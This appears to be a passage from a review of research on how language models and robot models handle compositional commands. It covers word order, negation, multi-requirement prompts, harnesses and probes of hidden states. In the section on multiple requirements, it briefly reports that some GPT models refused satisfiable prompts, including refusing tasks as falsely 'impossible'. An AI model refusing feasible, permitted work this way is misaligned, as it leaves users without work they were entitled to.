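| Person's name | 84.4% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Formula in letters | 53.1% | 93.8% | 94.0% | 93.5% | 91.5% |
| Letter for the person | 81.3% | 84.0% | 66.8% | 58.0% | 55.8% |

Evelo and colleagues conclude that models are better than people at writing formulas but worse at identifying what a phrase refers to. They suggest that models treat writing a formula as a translation exercise and have trouble with reference because they learn from text alone.

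The breakdown supports a narrower conclusion, because in English the models' average gap between formulas and persons was only about 3 percentage points. Nearly all of the overall gap therefore comes from the letters. On phrases with two relations, the models also named the right person more often than people did (90.3% compared with 82.8%). People did better at naming persons than at writing formulas, but this may be partly because they chose the person from a menu and had to type the formula.

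One model can be better than another at writing formulas but much worse at identifying people. With letters, Qwen2.5-32B wrote 97.2% of the formulas correctly but identified 44.4% of the people. On phrases with four relations, it identified the right person 20% of the time, barely better than picking one of the six at random. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a version of the same model with extra training in step-by-step reasoning, wrote fewer correct formulas (86.9%) but identified the right person 83.1% of the time.

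A correct formula is therefore most useful when a separate program evaluates it. Suppose a user says "Send the report to Amber's parent's friend". If a program looks up the formula in a directory, any correct formula leads to the right person. Qwen2.5's formulas in letters would then have led to the right person in about 97% of cases instead of 44%, although the program might have had to repair some formulas first, because the scoring ignored missing or extra closing brackets. If the model writes the formula and then chooses the recipient itself, someone also has to check the recipient. Even a correct recipient doesn't prove that the model interpreted the instruction correctly, since Amber's friend and Bryan's enemy could be the same person.

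The models in this test, which also included GPT-4.1, o3-mini and Llama 3.3, date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models probably score higher, especially since reasoning training helped so much with the hardest condition.

### Asking a model to state its rule

Xu and colleagues show the model every example and ask for a Python program that reproduces them all, which avoids the problem of held-out data. In their task, a string of four letters determines a 4 × 4 grid of dots and stars. Each letter controls four cells and has two possible values, so there are 2⁴ = 16 strings.

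The score depends on how much the program has to store. A program that understands the pattern needs eight entries, one for each value of each letter. Every entry links one letter to four cells, which makes 8 × (1 + 4) = 40 items. A lookup table links all four letters to all 16 cells for each string, which makes 16 × (4 + 16) = 320 items. Each grid that the program gets wrong adds 20 items. If L is the total, the score is

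100 × (320 − L) / 280

with limits at 0 and 100. A program with 40 items and three wrong grids has a total of 100 and scores 78.6. The measure turns the earlier distinction between a few general rules and a table of special cases into a number.

The columns of the next table show which cells each letter controlled.

| Model | A row | A 2 × 2 block | A column | Four random cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
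| o3-mini | 95.7 | 57.1 | 27.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 | 43.0 | 30.4 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.8 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.7 | 47.6 | 14.7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The examples are equally informative in every column, because comparing two strings that differ in one letter always shows which cells that letter controls. The models did best when those cells were next to each other in the text of the prompt, which suggests that they looked for a visible pattern instead of comparing strings.

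The programs also failed in different ways. With random cells, o3-mini reproduced almost every grid, but its programs averaged 318 items, about as many as a lookup table. GPT-4o's programs for rows were short, with 47 items, but got nearly all 16 grids wrong. Lack of programming skill was probably not the cause, because when Xu and colleagues described the rule for the random cells in words, the four models they checked turned it into a correct program at least 98% of the time.

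In another test, they showed four models 8 of the 16 examples and asked for the grids of new strings. The scores for these answers did not correlate significantly with the scores for the programs. With 2 × 2 blocks, for instance, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 got 86.7% of the new grids right but scored only 1.9 for its programs. A rule that a model writes on request is therefore poor evidence of how it arrives at its answers, and an inspector can rely on the rule only if the system runs it.

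The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do much better on such a small puzzle.

### The same goal in different words

*Same Goal, Different Words* (Abbas, Seraj and colleagues, October 2026) uses controlled pairs of commands to test whether three world-action models treat equivalent commands alike. These models generate a robot's movements along with predictions of future images from its cameras. In one simulated task, the robot has to move a mustard bottle, and two wordings describe the same final arrangement: "the mustard bottle is to the right of the raisin box" and "the raisin box is to the left of the mustard bottle".

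The researchers tested three models on 12 goals from 8 starting positions with three wordings each, for a total of 864 runs. The robots achieved the arrangement 12.2 percentage points less often when the description started with the object that stays put than when it started with the object to be moved. For the mustard task, success fell from 20 of 24 runs to 2 of 24.

A low score could mean that the system misunderstood the command, or that it understood the command correctly but moved badly. To distinguish these cases, Abbas and colleagues took ten of the goals and asked the language model inside each robot system which object to move, which object to compare it with and what the final relation should be. The table compares the results with the mustard runs.

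| Robot model | Commands understood, moved object first | Commands understood, other object first | Mustard placed, moved object first | Mustard placed, other object first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3 Nano | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Cosmos3 Edge | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| FLUX 3 Action | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

FLUX's failures look like misreadings. Its language model reversed the relation in all six commands it got wrong, including the mustard command, which it took to mean that the bottle should go on the left. Nano's failures on the mustard task don't fit this explanation, because its language model understood the command both from text alone and with the images from all eight starting positions. Either something went wrong between reading the command and moving, or the robot uses its language model differently from how it was used to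 answer the questions. Abbas and colleagues caution that their tests don't establish what caused the failures.

A high score can also be misleading. Nano never succeeded in getting a cube behind a bowl when the command mentioned the cube first, but succeeded in 7 of 8 runs when the command mentioned the bowl first. In the recording of one successful run, the robot moves the bowl instead of the cube. The scoring program counted this as a success because it checked whether the cube stayed behind the bowl for one second at any point in the run, not which object had moved.

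### The same words in a different order

A system can also fail by ignoring a change in wording that alters an instruction's meaning. "Back up the folder, then empty it" and "Empty the folder, then back it up" use the same words, but only the first preserves the files.

*Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) tested whether models use given words in the specified order when they write a sentence. For "dog, catch, throw, frisbee", a correct answer would be "A dog leaps to catch a thrown frisbee". The researchers put each of 192 four-word sets in all 24 possible orders and used six versions of the prompt, which made 27,648 prompts for each of 36 models.

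When asked to write a sentence using four given words in a specified order, the best model, Llama 3.1 405B, succeeded 74.4% of the time and GPT-4o 53.3% of the time. Without the phrase "in the specified order", the figures were 19.0% and 23.1%, so both models clearly responded to the instruction. Other models used a familiar word order despite the instruction. Given the words "dock", "dog", "jump" and "water", Gemma 2 2B wrote "The dog jumped off the dock into the water" for all 24 possible orders, although that sentence is correct for only one of them.

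A low score can mean either that a model misread the instruction or that it had trouble writing the sentence, because some orders make a natural sentence hard to produce. A good example in the prompt raised Llama's score to 87.8% but GPT-4o's only to 56.0%. All 36 models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may score higher.

### Negation and exceptions

Negation is a harder test of composition than it may seem. To follow "Do not use more or fewer than eight words", a system must apply "not" to the whole phrase "more or fewer than eight". If w is the number of words, the command requires ¬(w > 8 ∨ w < 8), which means w = 8.

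Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, gave models 100 short writing tasks and expressed the required number of words, N, in different ways. The table shows how often the eleven models in their main analysis produced exactly N words. Each prompt had only one length requirement, so the differences don't come from combining several requirements.

| Wording | Correct |
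|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |
| Use no word count except N. | 18.7% |

The last wording comes from a separate run, in which the plain command scored 49.2%. The target was the same in every row, so the differences can't be explained only by the fact that models are often bad at counting their own words. Five people also judged the wordings, and for each one, at least 90% of their judgements were that it required exactly N words.

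Negation can't fully explain the results either, because the double negative at the top did as well as the plain command. The three best wordings all contain the phrase "exactly N words", which may matter more. A comparison of positive commands on nine models shows the same pattern. The plain command scored 54.9%, a longer one that kept the phrase scored 48.2%, and "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", which breaks up the phrase, scored 36.7%. A model that responds to a familiar phrase will appear to understand the negation around it.

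Results for another requirement, to use a certain keyword exactly once, look more like a misreading. When the instruction told the models to avoid any other number of uses, the share of answers without the keyword rose from 22.8% to 58.9%. A system would leave out the keyword if it applied "avoid" to the keyword itself instead of to the wrong number of uses. But avoidance wording gave the best results when the task was to produce data in a strict format, with 20.6% correct compared with 13.1% for the plain command.

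The wording also affected which model ranked first. Claude Opus 4.8 did with the plain command, but with "Use no word count except N" it ranked fifth and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first. Some of the other models, such as GPT-4o mini, are much older, and GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning turned off, so current models with reasoning turned on may be less sensitive to wording.

*Semantic Gravity Wells*, a study from January 2026, distinguishes the ability to understand a ban from the ability to obey it. It reports that a ban partly suppresses the forbidden content even when models fail to comply, and takes this as evidence that they understood the ban. Breaking a ban therefore doesn't prove that a model misunderstood it.

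Robots had far more trouble with exceptions. In *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested three models that turn images and commands directly into movements, after training them on ordinary commands. GR00T, π₀ and π₀.₅ carried out 71.1%, 68.2% and 92.8% of ordinary commands, but only 1.1%, 15.4% and 2.6% of commands that ruled something out. A physical robot arm running π₀.₅ carried out 91.6% of ordinary commands and 12.4% of those that ruled something out.

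Some of these scores are worse than chance. Suppose the command is "place any food except the chips on the plate", and the table holds a hamburger, fries and chips. A robot that picked at random would choose an allowed item two times out of three. Success rates near zero suggest that the robots pick the object the command names, as if "except" weren't there.

Li and colleagues tried two remedies for π₀.₅. In one, a small language model first rewrote the command without the exclusion, for example as an instruction to place the hamburger on the plate. This raised success on commands with exclusions to 55.7% but lowered it on ordinary commands to 71.6%. Extra training, the other remedy, raised success on commands with exclusions to 88.5% and left success on ordinary commands almost unchanged. The training used a fixed set of commands with exclusions, each paired with ordinary commands that would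 satisfy it, so the result doesn't show that the robot can handle exclusions it wasn't trained on.

The rewriting method produces a sentence that a person can read before the robot moves, an advantage that the scores don't measure. If that sentence names the chips, the person can stop the robot. Extra training changes the robot's behaviour without producing anything to read.

### Testing scope in commands

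None of these tests requires a model to carry out a command with two scope readings. Kamath and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could identify the scope reading that people prefer. But newer models have since replaced the ones they used, and identifying a preferred reading is a different task from acting on it.

A tester could fill this gap by running the folder command alongside two unambiguous versions, "Choose one report and copy it to every folder" and "For each folder, choose a report and copy it there". Suppose the folders end up with different reports in 60 of 100 runs of the "for each folder" version, in none of the "choose one report" runs, and in 6 of 100 runs of the original command. If the model acts on a given reading the same way regardless of wording, it gave the original command the "for each folder" reading in about 6/60, or 10%, of runs.

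The comparison fails if the model always picks the first file on the list. All three commands would then put the same report in every folder, and the tester would need access rules that make the two readings produce different results.

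## Commands that combine several requirements

Many commands join requirements with "and", which makes their meaning easy to compose. If each requirement denotes a set of acceptable outcomes, the whole command denotes the outcomes that belong to every set. On the any-report reading, "Copy a report to every folder" allows 81 outcomes. Adding "never use Report 3" leaves 2⁴ = 16. Adding "use at least two different reports" rules out the two outcomes in which all four folders get the same report, which leaves 14. If two requirements contradict each other, no outcomes are left, and a program can often detect this before the system acts.

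The system has to meet every requirement in a command, so even a low error rate on each one can make it fail often. If a command has eight requirements and the system meets each one 95% of the time, with independent failures, it will meet all eight about 66% of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66).

### Up to twelve requirements at once

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tests 15 models on prompts with 1 to 12 requirements each. One prompt asks for a short essay on renewable energy that has exactly three paragraphs, never uses the letter "e", has no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". A program checks each of the 36 types of requirement.

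Checking responses with a program matters because language models can be lenient judges. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki et al., 2025) tested models on up to ten instructions at once. With ten, a program passed 21.3% of the responses as following every instruction, while GPT-4o passed 65.7%.

In Vasileva's tests, when a prompt had one requirement, the models met it 70.7% of the time. When a prompt had eight, they met each one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, fell below half at seven requirements, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. Models also have trouble when requirements arrive over several turns of a conversation. *ComplexIF* (2026) tested this, and the best of 14 models met every checkable requirement in 48.4% of tasks.

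Some of the low scores Vasileva reports reflect misuse of answer tags more than failure to meet the requirements. Models had to put their final response between these tags, and the program scored only that part. If the tags were missing, it scored everything, including the model's working, so a response could fail a rule against using the letter "k" because the working mentioned that letter. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags correctly in only 47% of its responses, Kimi K2.6 in 67% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 73%.

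Length limits also affected the rankings. Most models could write up to 4,096 tokens (words or word fragments). Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when its limit went up to 16,384.

### Are the failures independent?

Vasileva concludes that failures within a response are nearly independent, so the chance of meeting all the requirements is roughly the product of the chances of meeting each one. The averages don't seem to fit this, because 0.41⁸ is less than 0.1%, but the models met all eight requirements 5.7% of the time.

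Part of the gap comes from averaging over very different models. The table shows how often each model met a given requirement when there were eight, and how often it would meet all eight if success on each were independent.

| Model | Each requirement | Each rate to the eighth power |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | 17.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.3% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 53.8% | 0.7% |
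| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.2% | 0.4% |
| Average of the other 11 | 32.9% | 0.07% |
| Average of all 15 | 40.8% | 1.5% |

Calculating each model's chance separately raises the prediction from under 0.1% to 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 alone accounts for three-quarters of that.

Differences between requirements can widen the gap further, but only if easy requirements tend to appear in the same prompts. Suppose a model meets two easy requirements 90% of the time each and two hard ones 10% of the time each. If each prompt pairs an easy requirement with a hard one, the model meets both 9% of the time. If one prompt has the two easy ones and another the two hard ones, it meets both 81% and 1% of the time, or 41% on average. The average rate per requirement is 50% in both cases, and squaring it gives 25%. When requirements are mixed at random, the two effects roughly cancel out. For Vasileva's prompts, a program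 rejected about 82% of the possible sets of eight requirements as incompatible, so the mix was not purely random and some easy requirements may have appeared together more often.

A refusal breaks most requirements at once, and a response without answer tags can do the same. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the prompts they failed, even though it was possible to meet all the requirements.

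Vasileva tested independence directly by measuring the correlation between failures for pairs of requirements, which is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The average over 601 pairs was 0.067. The highest correlations were between requirements that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, the correlation was 0.50 between requiring a certain number of sentences and requiring the first letters of the sentences to spell a given word, since a response with too few sentences fails both.

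But weak correlations between pairs can have a large effect on the chance of meeting all eight requirements. In the beta-binomial, a standard statistical model for correlated successes, a 41% chance per requirement and a correlation of 0.067 give about a 0.5% chance of meeting all eight, six times the figure for independence. Vasileva multiplied the average rates of the requirements in each prompt, and the result for eight requirements was also about 4 percentage points below the actual rate. Most pairs are therefore close to independent, but assuming independence is a poor way to predict how often a model will carry out the whole command.

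Requirements can also work against each other. *VCIFBench* (2026), a test of instructions about videos, notes that asking for a persona or tone can encourage a model to start with a greeting, which breaks a rule about the exact opening words.

### Each requirement also becomes harder

GPT-5.5 met all seven requirements in a prompt less than half the time, which is lower than its success rate on single requirements would predict. It met single requirements 98.4% of the time, and at that rate it would have met all seven 0.984⁷ = 89% of the time if failures were independent. But with seven in the prompt, it met each one only 83.8% of the time. Across all models, each added requirement reduced the rate to about 92% of its previous value. Failures in a response can therefore be nearly independent of each other even though each becomes more likely as the number of requirements increases.

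Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, designed an experiment to isolate this effect. They used complete, unrelated tasks, such as graduate-level science questions. For each model, they kept only the tasks it had solved in all three separate attempts, then put several of them, unchanged, in one prompt. A task that a model solves 80% of the time has a 51% chance of passing this filter, so they remeasured the baseline accuracy in new runs.

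Claude Opus 5's accuracy on the science questions still fell by about 7 percentage points when a prompt contained ten of them. If its accuracy started close to 100% and its errors were independent, it would get all ten right about 48% of the time (0.93¹⁰).

Li and colleagues think the cause is that models reason less about each task when there are more of them. They measured this in seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If T(k) is the number of reasoning tokens a model spends on a task when the prompt contains k tasks, the typical pattern was

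T(k) / T(1) ≈ k^−0.54

With ten tasks, this is 10^−0.54 = 0.29, so each task gets 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. A task that takes 2,000 tokens of reasoning alone would get about 580.

Grouping tasks shortened the reasoning for short and long tasks by about the same proportion, but accuracy fell most on tasks that needed long reasoning and usually did not fall on simple factual questions. Li and colleagues also gave models single tasks and cut off their reasoning at the length it had when the tasks were grouped. Accuracy again fell most on tasks with long reasoning, which supports their explanation, although the sudden cut lowered accuracy more than grouping did.

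The 29% figure doesn't apply to every model. For Qwen3.8 27B, the typical exponent was −0.15, which leaves 71% of the reasoning per task at ten tasks. The researchers did not measure how Claude Opus 5 divided its reasoning. Its total output per task fell by 18% when a prompt contained six tasks, whereas an exponent of −0.54 would cut reasoning by 62%, so it is less clear that shorter reasoning caused its errors.

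The two studies' results are compatible, although Vasileva examined which requirements fail together in a prompt of a given size and Li and colleagues examined whether performance on each task declines as the prompt grows. Vasileva's data show the same kind of decline and hint at the same cause, since DeepSeek V4 Pro fell below half at five requirements instead of three when it had more room to write. Vasileva attributes the collapse to accumulated failures rather than interference between requirements. This is reasonable if "interference" means that particular pairs clash, but it doesn't rule out that all the requirements draw on the same limited amount of reasoning.

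Neither study supports a fixed limit on how many requirements a model can handle. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) gave GPT-4o mini lists of rules that each replaced one word with another in a meaningless text. The model, which is much weaker than GPT-5.5, could handle about 37 rules while still making 95% of the replacements correctly. These rules are much simpler than Vasileva's, and the 95% is the share of individual replacements made correctly, not the share of texts completed without errors.

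### Planning, retries and regrouping

Vasileva tested three remedies, each on three models. Asking a model to plan before writing made no consistent difference. Asking it to check and correct its response raised the share of fully correct responses by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but had no effect for Claude Opus 4.7.

The third remedy was to generate five responses and count a success if any of them met every requirement. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of five succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁵, which is 67% for p = 0.2. The largest gains were 22 to 24 percentage points, less than half of the 51 to 54 that independent attempts would have produced, because the models tended to repeat their mistakes. This remedy also requires a way to identify the successful response. A program can check the number of paragraphs,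 but not whether a user wanted the same report in every folder.

Li and colleagues changed which tasks share a prompt. If a task failed in a large group, they put it in a small group or gave it its own prompt. They put the other tasks in large groups. This used 43% fewer tokens on average than giving every task its own prompt, with no loss of accuracy.

The method depends on knowing which tasks are fragile. The researchers identified these by running each task many times and comparing the answers with known solutions, which is impractical for a new command. They also trained a small program to predict fragility from a task's wording. It worked fairly well for the open-weight models, but with Claude Opus 5 it saved almost no tokens and accuracy fell by 2 points. Regrouping also doesn't help with Vasileva's prompts, where the requirements all apply to the same essay.

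### Splitting a command into separate calls

Another approach is to have a program divide the job. A harness is the software that determines what text a language model receives and what happens to its output. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies a recursive harness, in which the model writes code that can pass parts of a job to fresh copies of the system. Each copy receives only its own part, so the text it processes stays short and familiar.

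Researchers tested a system on chains of four tasks, in which it had to solve each task to receive the next. RLM-27B, a model they had trained to use the harness, solved 97.5% of these tasks when given each one separately. At that rate, it should complete about 90% of the chains (0.975⁴), but it completed only 55.2% because it worked through all four tasks in one growing record.

Zhang and colleagues then trained it to solve the first task and pass the rest of the chain to a fresh copy, which raised the figure to 77.5%. When they only suggested this strategy in the prompt, the figure fell to 47.2%. For the untrained base model, it fell from 19.3% to 12.4% with the suggestion and to 9.9% with the extra training. Splitting a job therefore helps only if the model can solve the parts and has learned when to pass them on.

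This resembles the prompting method that split SCAN commands into smaller ones, but here the split is in code that the system runs. As with programs in a domain-specific language, an inspector can read it and see how the system divided the command. For the folder command, the code might look like this:

```
for folder in folders:
    call_model("Copy a report to this folder", folder)
```

Each call chooses its own report, so this split imposes the reading in which each part of the command can use any report. A requirement that connects the parts, such as "use at least two different reports", is not enforced unless the program checks it after all the calls.

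### Misreading a command or failing to carry it out

As with the robots, a wrong result can come from misreading the command or from failing to carry out a correct reading. An essay with four paragraphs instead of three could result from either error.

In one of Vasileva's examples, Claude Opus 4.7 clearly failed to carry out a command that it understood. The prompt asked for seven sentences whose lengths form a palindrome, so that the first has as many words as the last, the second as many as the sixth, and so on. The model drafted sentences, counted the words and corrected mistakes, which shows that it understood the pattern. But its final sentences had 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9 words, so two of the three pairs were off by one. Llama 3.1 405B passed by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order at the end. This met the requirement as written, though a user would probably have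 wanted seven different sentences.

Vasileva also looks for signs of understanding in partial scores. For the rule that no word may appear twice, responses averaged a partial score of 78.6%, but only 28.4% passed. Vasileva takes such a gap to mean that models understand a requirement but can't maintain it throughout the text. A high partial score is weak evidence of understanding when ordinary text almost satisfies the rule anyway. Most words in a short essay appear only once, so a model that ignored the rule could also score high.

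Li and colleagues' design provides better evidence. Each model had already solved the same tasks with the same wording, so it could understand them. Errors that appear only when the tasks share a prompt are therefore more likely to be failures to carry them out. There are exceptions, such as a small model that often ignored the required answer format when it received several questions at once.

Other failures fall between the two categories. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes requirements that a model overlooks from requirements that it sees as conflicting. A model that never takes a requirement into account has read the command incompletely, but one that takes it into account and forgets it halfway through has read the command correctly. In 443 of the 493 cases in which GPT-5.2 failed to avoid a forbidden letter,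 it refused the task, wrongly calling it impossible. It may have understood the command correctly and misjudged whether it could be done.

Most of Vasileva's requirements are hard to misread, because each one is a separate sentence with an exact condition. The low scores therefore mainly reflect failures to carry out commands, and showing the user a correct reading in advance would not have prevented most of these failures. Someone also has to check the result against every requirement. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a test of tool-using agents, 30.6% of failed attempts passed every check on the final state and the final message but still violated an instruction.

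A user could tell the two kinds of failure apart by having the system first write a small program to check each requirement. If an essay must have "exactly three paragraphs", the program would count paragraphs. If the program is right and the essay fails the check, the system read the requirement correctly but didn't carry it out. If the program counts lines instead, the system misread the requirement, and the user can see this before the system writes the essay. The system could then run the same programs on its output, although requirements such as "use a friendly tone" would still need a human judge.

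## Measurements inside the model

A program that a model writes to check its own output is good evidence of how the model interpreted a command, but the model could still act on a different interpretation. The model's actions result directly from the numbers it computes while processing the command, so some researchers look for its interpretation in those numbers.

After every layer, a transformer has a list of numbers for each word, called the word's hidden state. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each hidden state. If it treats each word as one unit, it computes 6 × 12 × 768 = 55,296 numbers for the six-word instruction "Copy a report to every folder". Current models compute far more, and none of the numbers are labeled with what they represent.

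### Probes and interventions

To build a probe, researchers label a set of inputs with some property, run the model on them and record the hidden states from one layer. They then train the probe to predict the labels from these states and test it on new inputs. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), such studies have recovered a broad range of grammatical information from hidden states.

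A probe that predicts with 99% accuracy whether a command requires the same report in every folder may have learned to solve the problem on its own. If its training examples were "Choose one report and copy it to every folder" and "For each folder, choose a report and copy it there", it could succeed by detecting the word "each".

The probe may also rely on numbers that the model doesn't use. For example, a hidden state could have two numbers, where the first is 1 for same-report commands and 0 for all others, but the next layer uses only the second. A probe that read the first number would always be right, but changing that number would have no effect on the files.

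An intervention tests whether the model uses information in its hidden state by changing that state and checking the output. Researchers can remove a property from the hidden state or copy a hidden state from one run of the model into another. For example, they could copy hidden state values from a run on the "choose one report" command into a run on the "for each folder" command. If the folders then all receive the same report, the copied values encode the difference between the two commands, and the model uses it.

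If the model instead stops copying files, the intervention may simply have broken something. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains that more powerful interventions may damage more unrelated information. A specific change that the researchers predicted is therefore better evidence than a failure.

Researchers have looked for compositional structure with both methods. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that a simple probe could read the current properties of things in a text from the hidden states of two early transformers, and that altering those states changed the models' output in predictable ways. In 2022, Shikhar Murty and colleagues introduced tree projections, which approximate a transformer's processing of a sentence with a tree of phrases. In 2023, Michael Lepori and colleagues found evidence that networks can develop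 separate components for different parts of a task. Moisio and colleagues cite the 2022 and 2023 studies as evidence that transformers have some compositional representations, but note that later work found such representations in models that did not behave compositionally.

### Homomorphism error

Montague required the meaning of a whole to follow from the meanings of its parts by a fixed operation. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, turned this requirement into a measurement of hidden states. Their homomorphism error at a given layer is

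HE = average of d(Φ(e₁ ∘ e₂), Φ(e₁) ⋆ Φ(e₂))

Here Φ(e) is the hidden state for expression e, and e₁ ∘ e₂ is the phrase formed by joining e₁ and e₂. The operator ⋆ predicts the phrase's hidden state from those of its parts, and d is the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual states. Nobody knows in advance how a network combines hidden states, so An and Du trained the operator on examples. They used three kinds of operator, including a linear one and a small neural network, and averaged the operators' errors.

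An and Du trained small transformers on a language like SCAN, with modifiers such as "twice" and the connector "then". In most experiments, training commands had at most two verbs and test commands had 5 to 12, so the test measured generalisation to longer commands. They also inserted up to 15 meaningless words, such as "foo", into the training commands.

As the number of meaningless words rose from 0 to 15, the error for modifiers rose from about 0.002 to 0.012, and average accuracy on the test commands fell from about 47% to 42%. A curve fitted to the averages for each noise level explained 73% of the variation in accuracy. But accuracy varied by only about 5 percentage points, and the added noise could have raised the error and lowered accuracy separately.

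To test for a causal link, An and Du added the modifier error to the training loss. In a comparison using five random starting points, this reduced the error and improved accuracy on the test commands relative to ordinary training (p = 0.023).

### Low error without composition

An and Du average the hidden states for "jump" and "twice" to get the hidden state for "jump twice". If the state for "jump" is (1, 2) and the state for "twice" is (3, 0), the state for the phrase is (2, 1). In the training experiment, the operator receives both parts as input, so it can reach zero error by averaging them. It can do this for any network, even an untrained one with random values.

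The formula for measuring modifier error gives the operator only the verb's hidden state, but An and Du don't make clear which version they used for the correlation. The operator then has to estimate the contribution of "twice", which is easy if "twice" has the same hidden state in every command. With the numbers above, the operator would halve the verb's state and add (1.5, 0). A network that processed the words separately and never combined them could therefore have zero error.

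Noise may have raised the modifier error because meaningless words nearby can change the hidden state of "twice" and make it harder to predict. The error for "then" changed little. The operator for "then" receives the two parts it has to average, so its error can always reach zero.

Halving every number in the hidden states divides the squared error by four without changing how the network combines words. The extra training term may therefore have improved accuracy just by keeping the hidden states small, and An and Du did not compare it with a plain penalty on size. Their result shows that the term helped these small networks, but not that it made them more compositional.

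A better measurement would take the hidden state the network computes at the end of "jump twice" and train an operator to predict it from the hidden states for "jump" and "twice" processed separately. Testing the operator on verbs it had not trained on would show whether it had learned a general rule. Without that test, a sufficiently flexible operator could succeed by treating each phrase as a special case, just as some assignments of meaning pass the substitution test trivially.

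### Stable signals and erratic answers

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared what models answer with what probes can recover from their hidden states. They used three tasks:

- AddOne asks whether a sentence still follows when someone removes an adjective. "The runner set a new record" implies that the runner set a record, but the arrest of an alleged thief doesn't imply the arrest of a thief.
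- PLANE asks whether an adjective carries over to a broader category. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal.
- CompComb asks which of two expressions is closer to a noun. For "coat", the answer is "trenchcoat", not "turncoat".

The table gives scores for four families of models. Each cell lists the scores of the base model, a version trained to follow instructions, and a larger model. AddOne and PLANE use a weighted F1 score, and CompComb uses the percentage of correct answers.

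| Family | AddOne | PLANE | CompComb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 78.0 / 18.0 / 78.5 | 36.7 / 33.7 / 35.4 | 66.7 / 72.6 / 45.9 |
| CodeLlama | 78.5 / 75.4 / 54.9 | 33.3 / 42.7 / 33.3 | 95.6 / 71.1 / 93.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 77.6 / 20.9 / 12.6 | 33.3 / 34.6 / 38.1 | 77.0 / 73.3 / 71.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 78.5 / 29.6 / 59.8 | 33.3 / 33.3 / 36.8 | 77.0 / 73.3 / 45.2 |

Neither instruction training nor greater size consistently improved the models' answers, but the signals in their hidden states were much more stable. For AddOne and PLANE, the researchers trained linear probes on every fifth layer, and for CompComb they checked whether the hidden state for "coat" was closer to "trenchcoat" than to "turncoat". Results were consistently above chance in all four model families. Dhar and colleagues conclude that models encode how adjectives and nouns combine but often fail to use this in their answers.

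A simpler explanation for the erratic answers may be that some models gave the same answer every time. Five models scored exactly 33.33 on PLANE, which is what a model would get by always giving the same answer if both answers were equally common. Three scored exactly 78.49 on AddOne. A model that always gave the same answer would get that score if the answer were right about 85.3% of the time, and a model that always gave the other answer would score about 4. LLaMA 2's score may therefore have dropped from 78.0 to 18.0 mainly because the instruction-trained version favoured a different answer.

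The probes also had an advantage over the models because they could learn which adjectives usually go with which answer from 4,481 training examples in AddOne and 60,012 in PLANE, while the models had to answer from a prompt. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show a causal link between the signals and the answers. The models have 2 to 14 billion parameters and are several generations old, so current ones may answer much better.

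### Information from the prompt that models don't use

Some commands depend on information earlier in the prompt, such as a description of how a user's folders are organised. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use structure they have to work out from the prompt. They placed unrelated words on a grid and gave models a long sequence of words produced by moving between neighbouring squares. In three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2, they confirmed an earlier finding that hidden states come to reflect such a grid, with neighbouring words getting more similar states.

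The models could continue the sequence with a valid neighbour if they did so immediately. They had trouble when the sequence was in the user's message and a few formatting symbols came before the answer, even though their hidden states reflected the grid about equally well in both cases.

In a harder task, each example paired a word with another a fixed move away, such as two squares down, and the model had to apply the same move to a new word. On a 4 × 4 grid, accuracy reached about 40% for moves of one or two squares. Picking a random neighbour gives about 30% for moves of one square. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75%, so they could work out the rule when the grid was explicit.

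GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning, did better when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. With explicit coordinates, the Gemini models got nearly everything right. Lepori and colleagues could not examine these models' hidden states. Newer models may do better.

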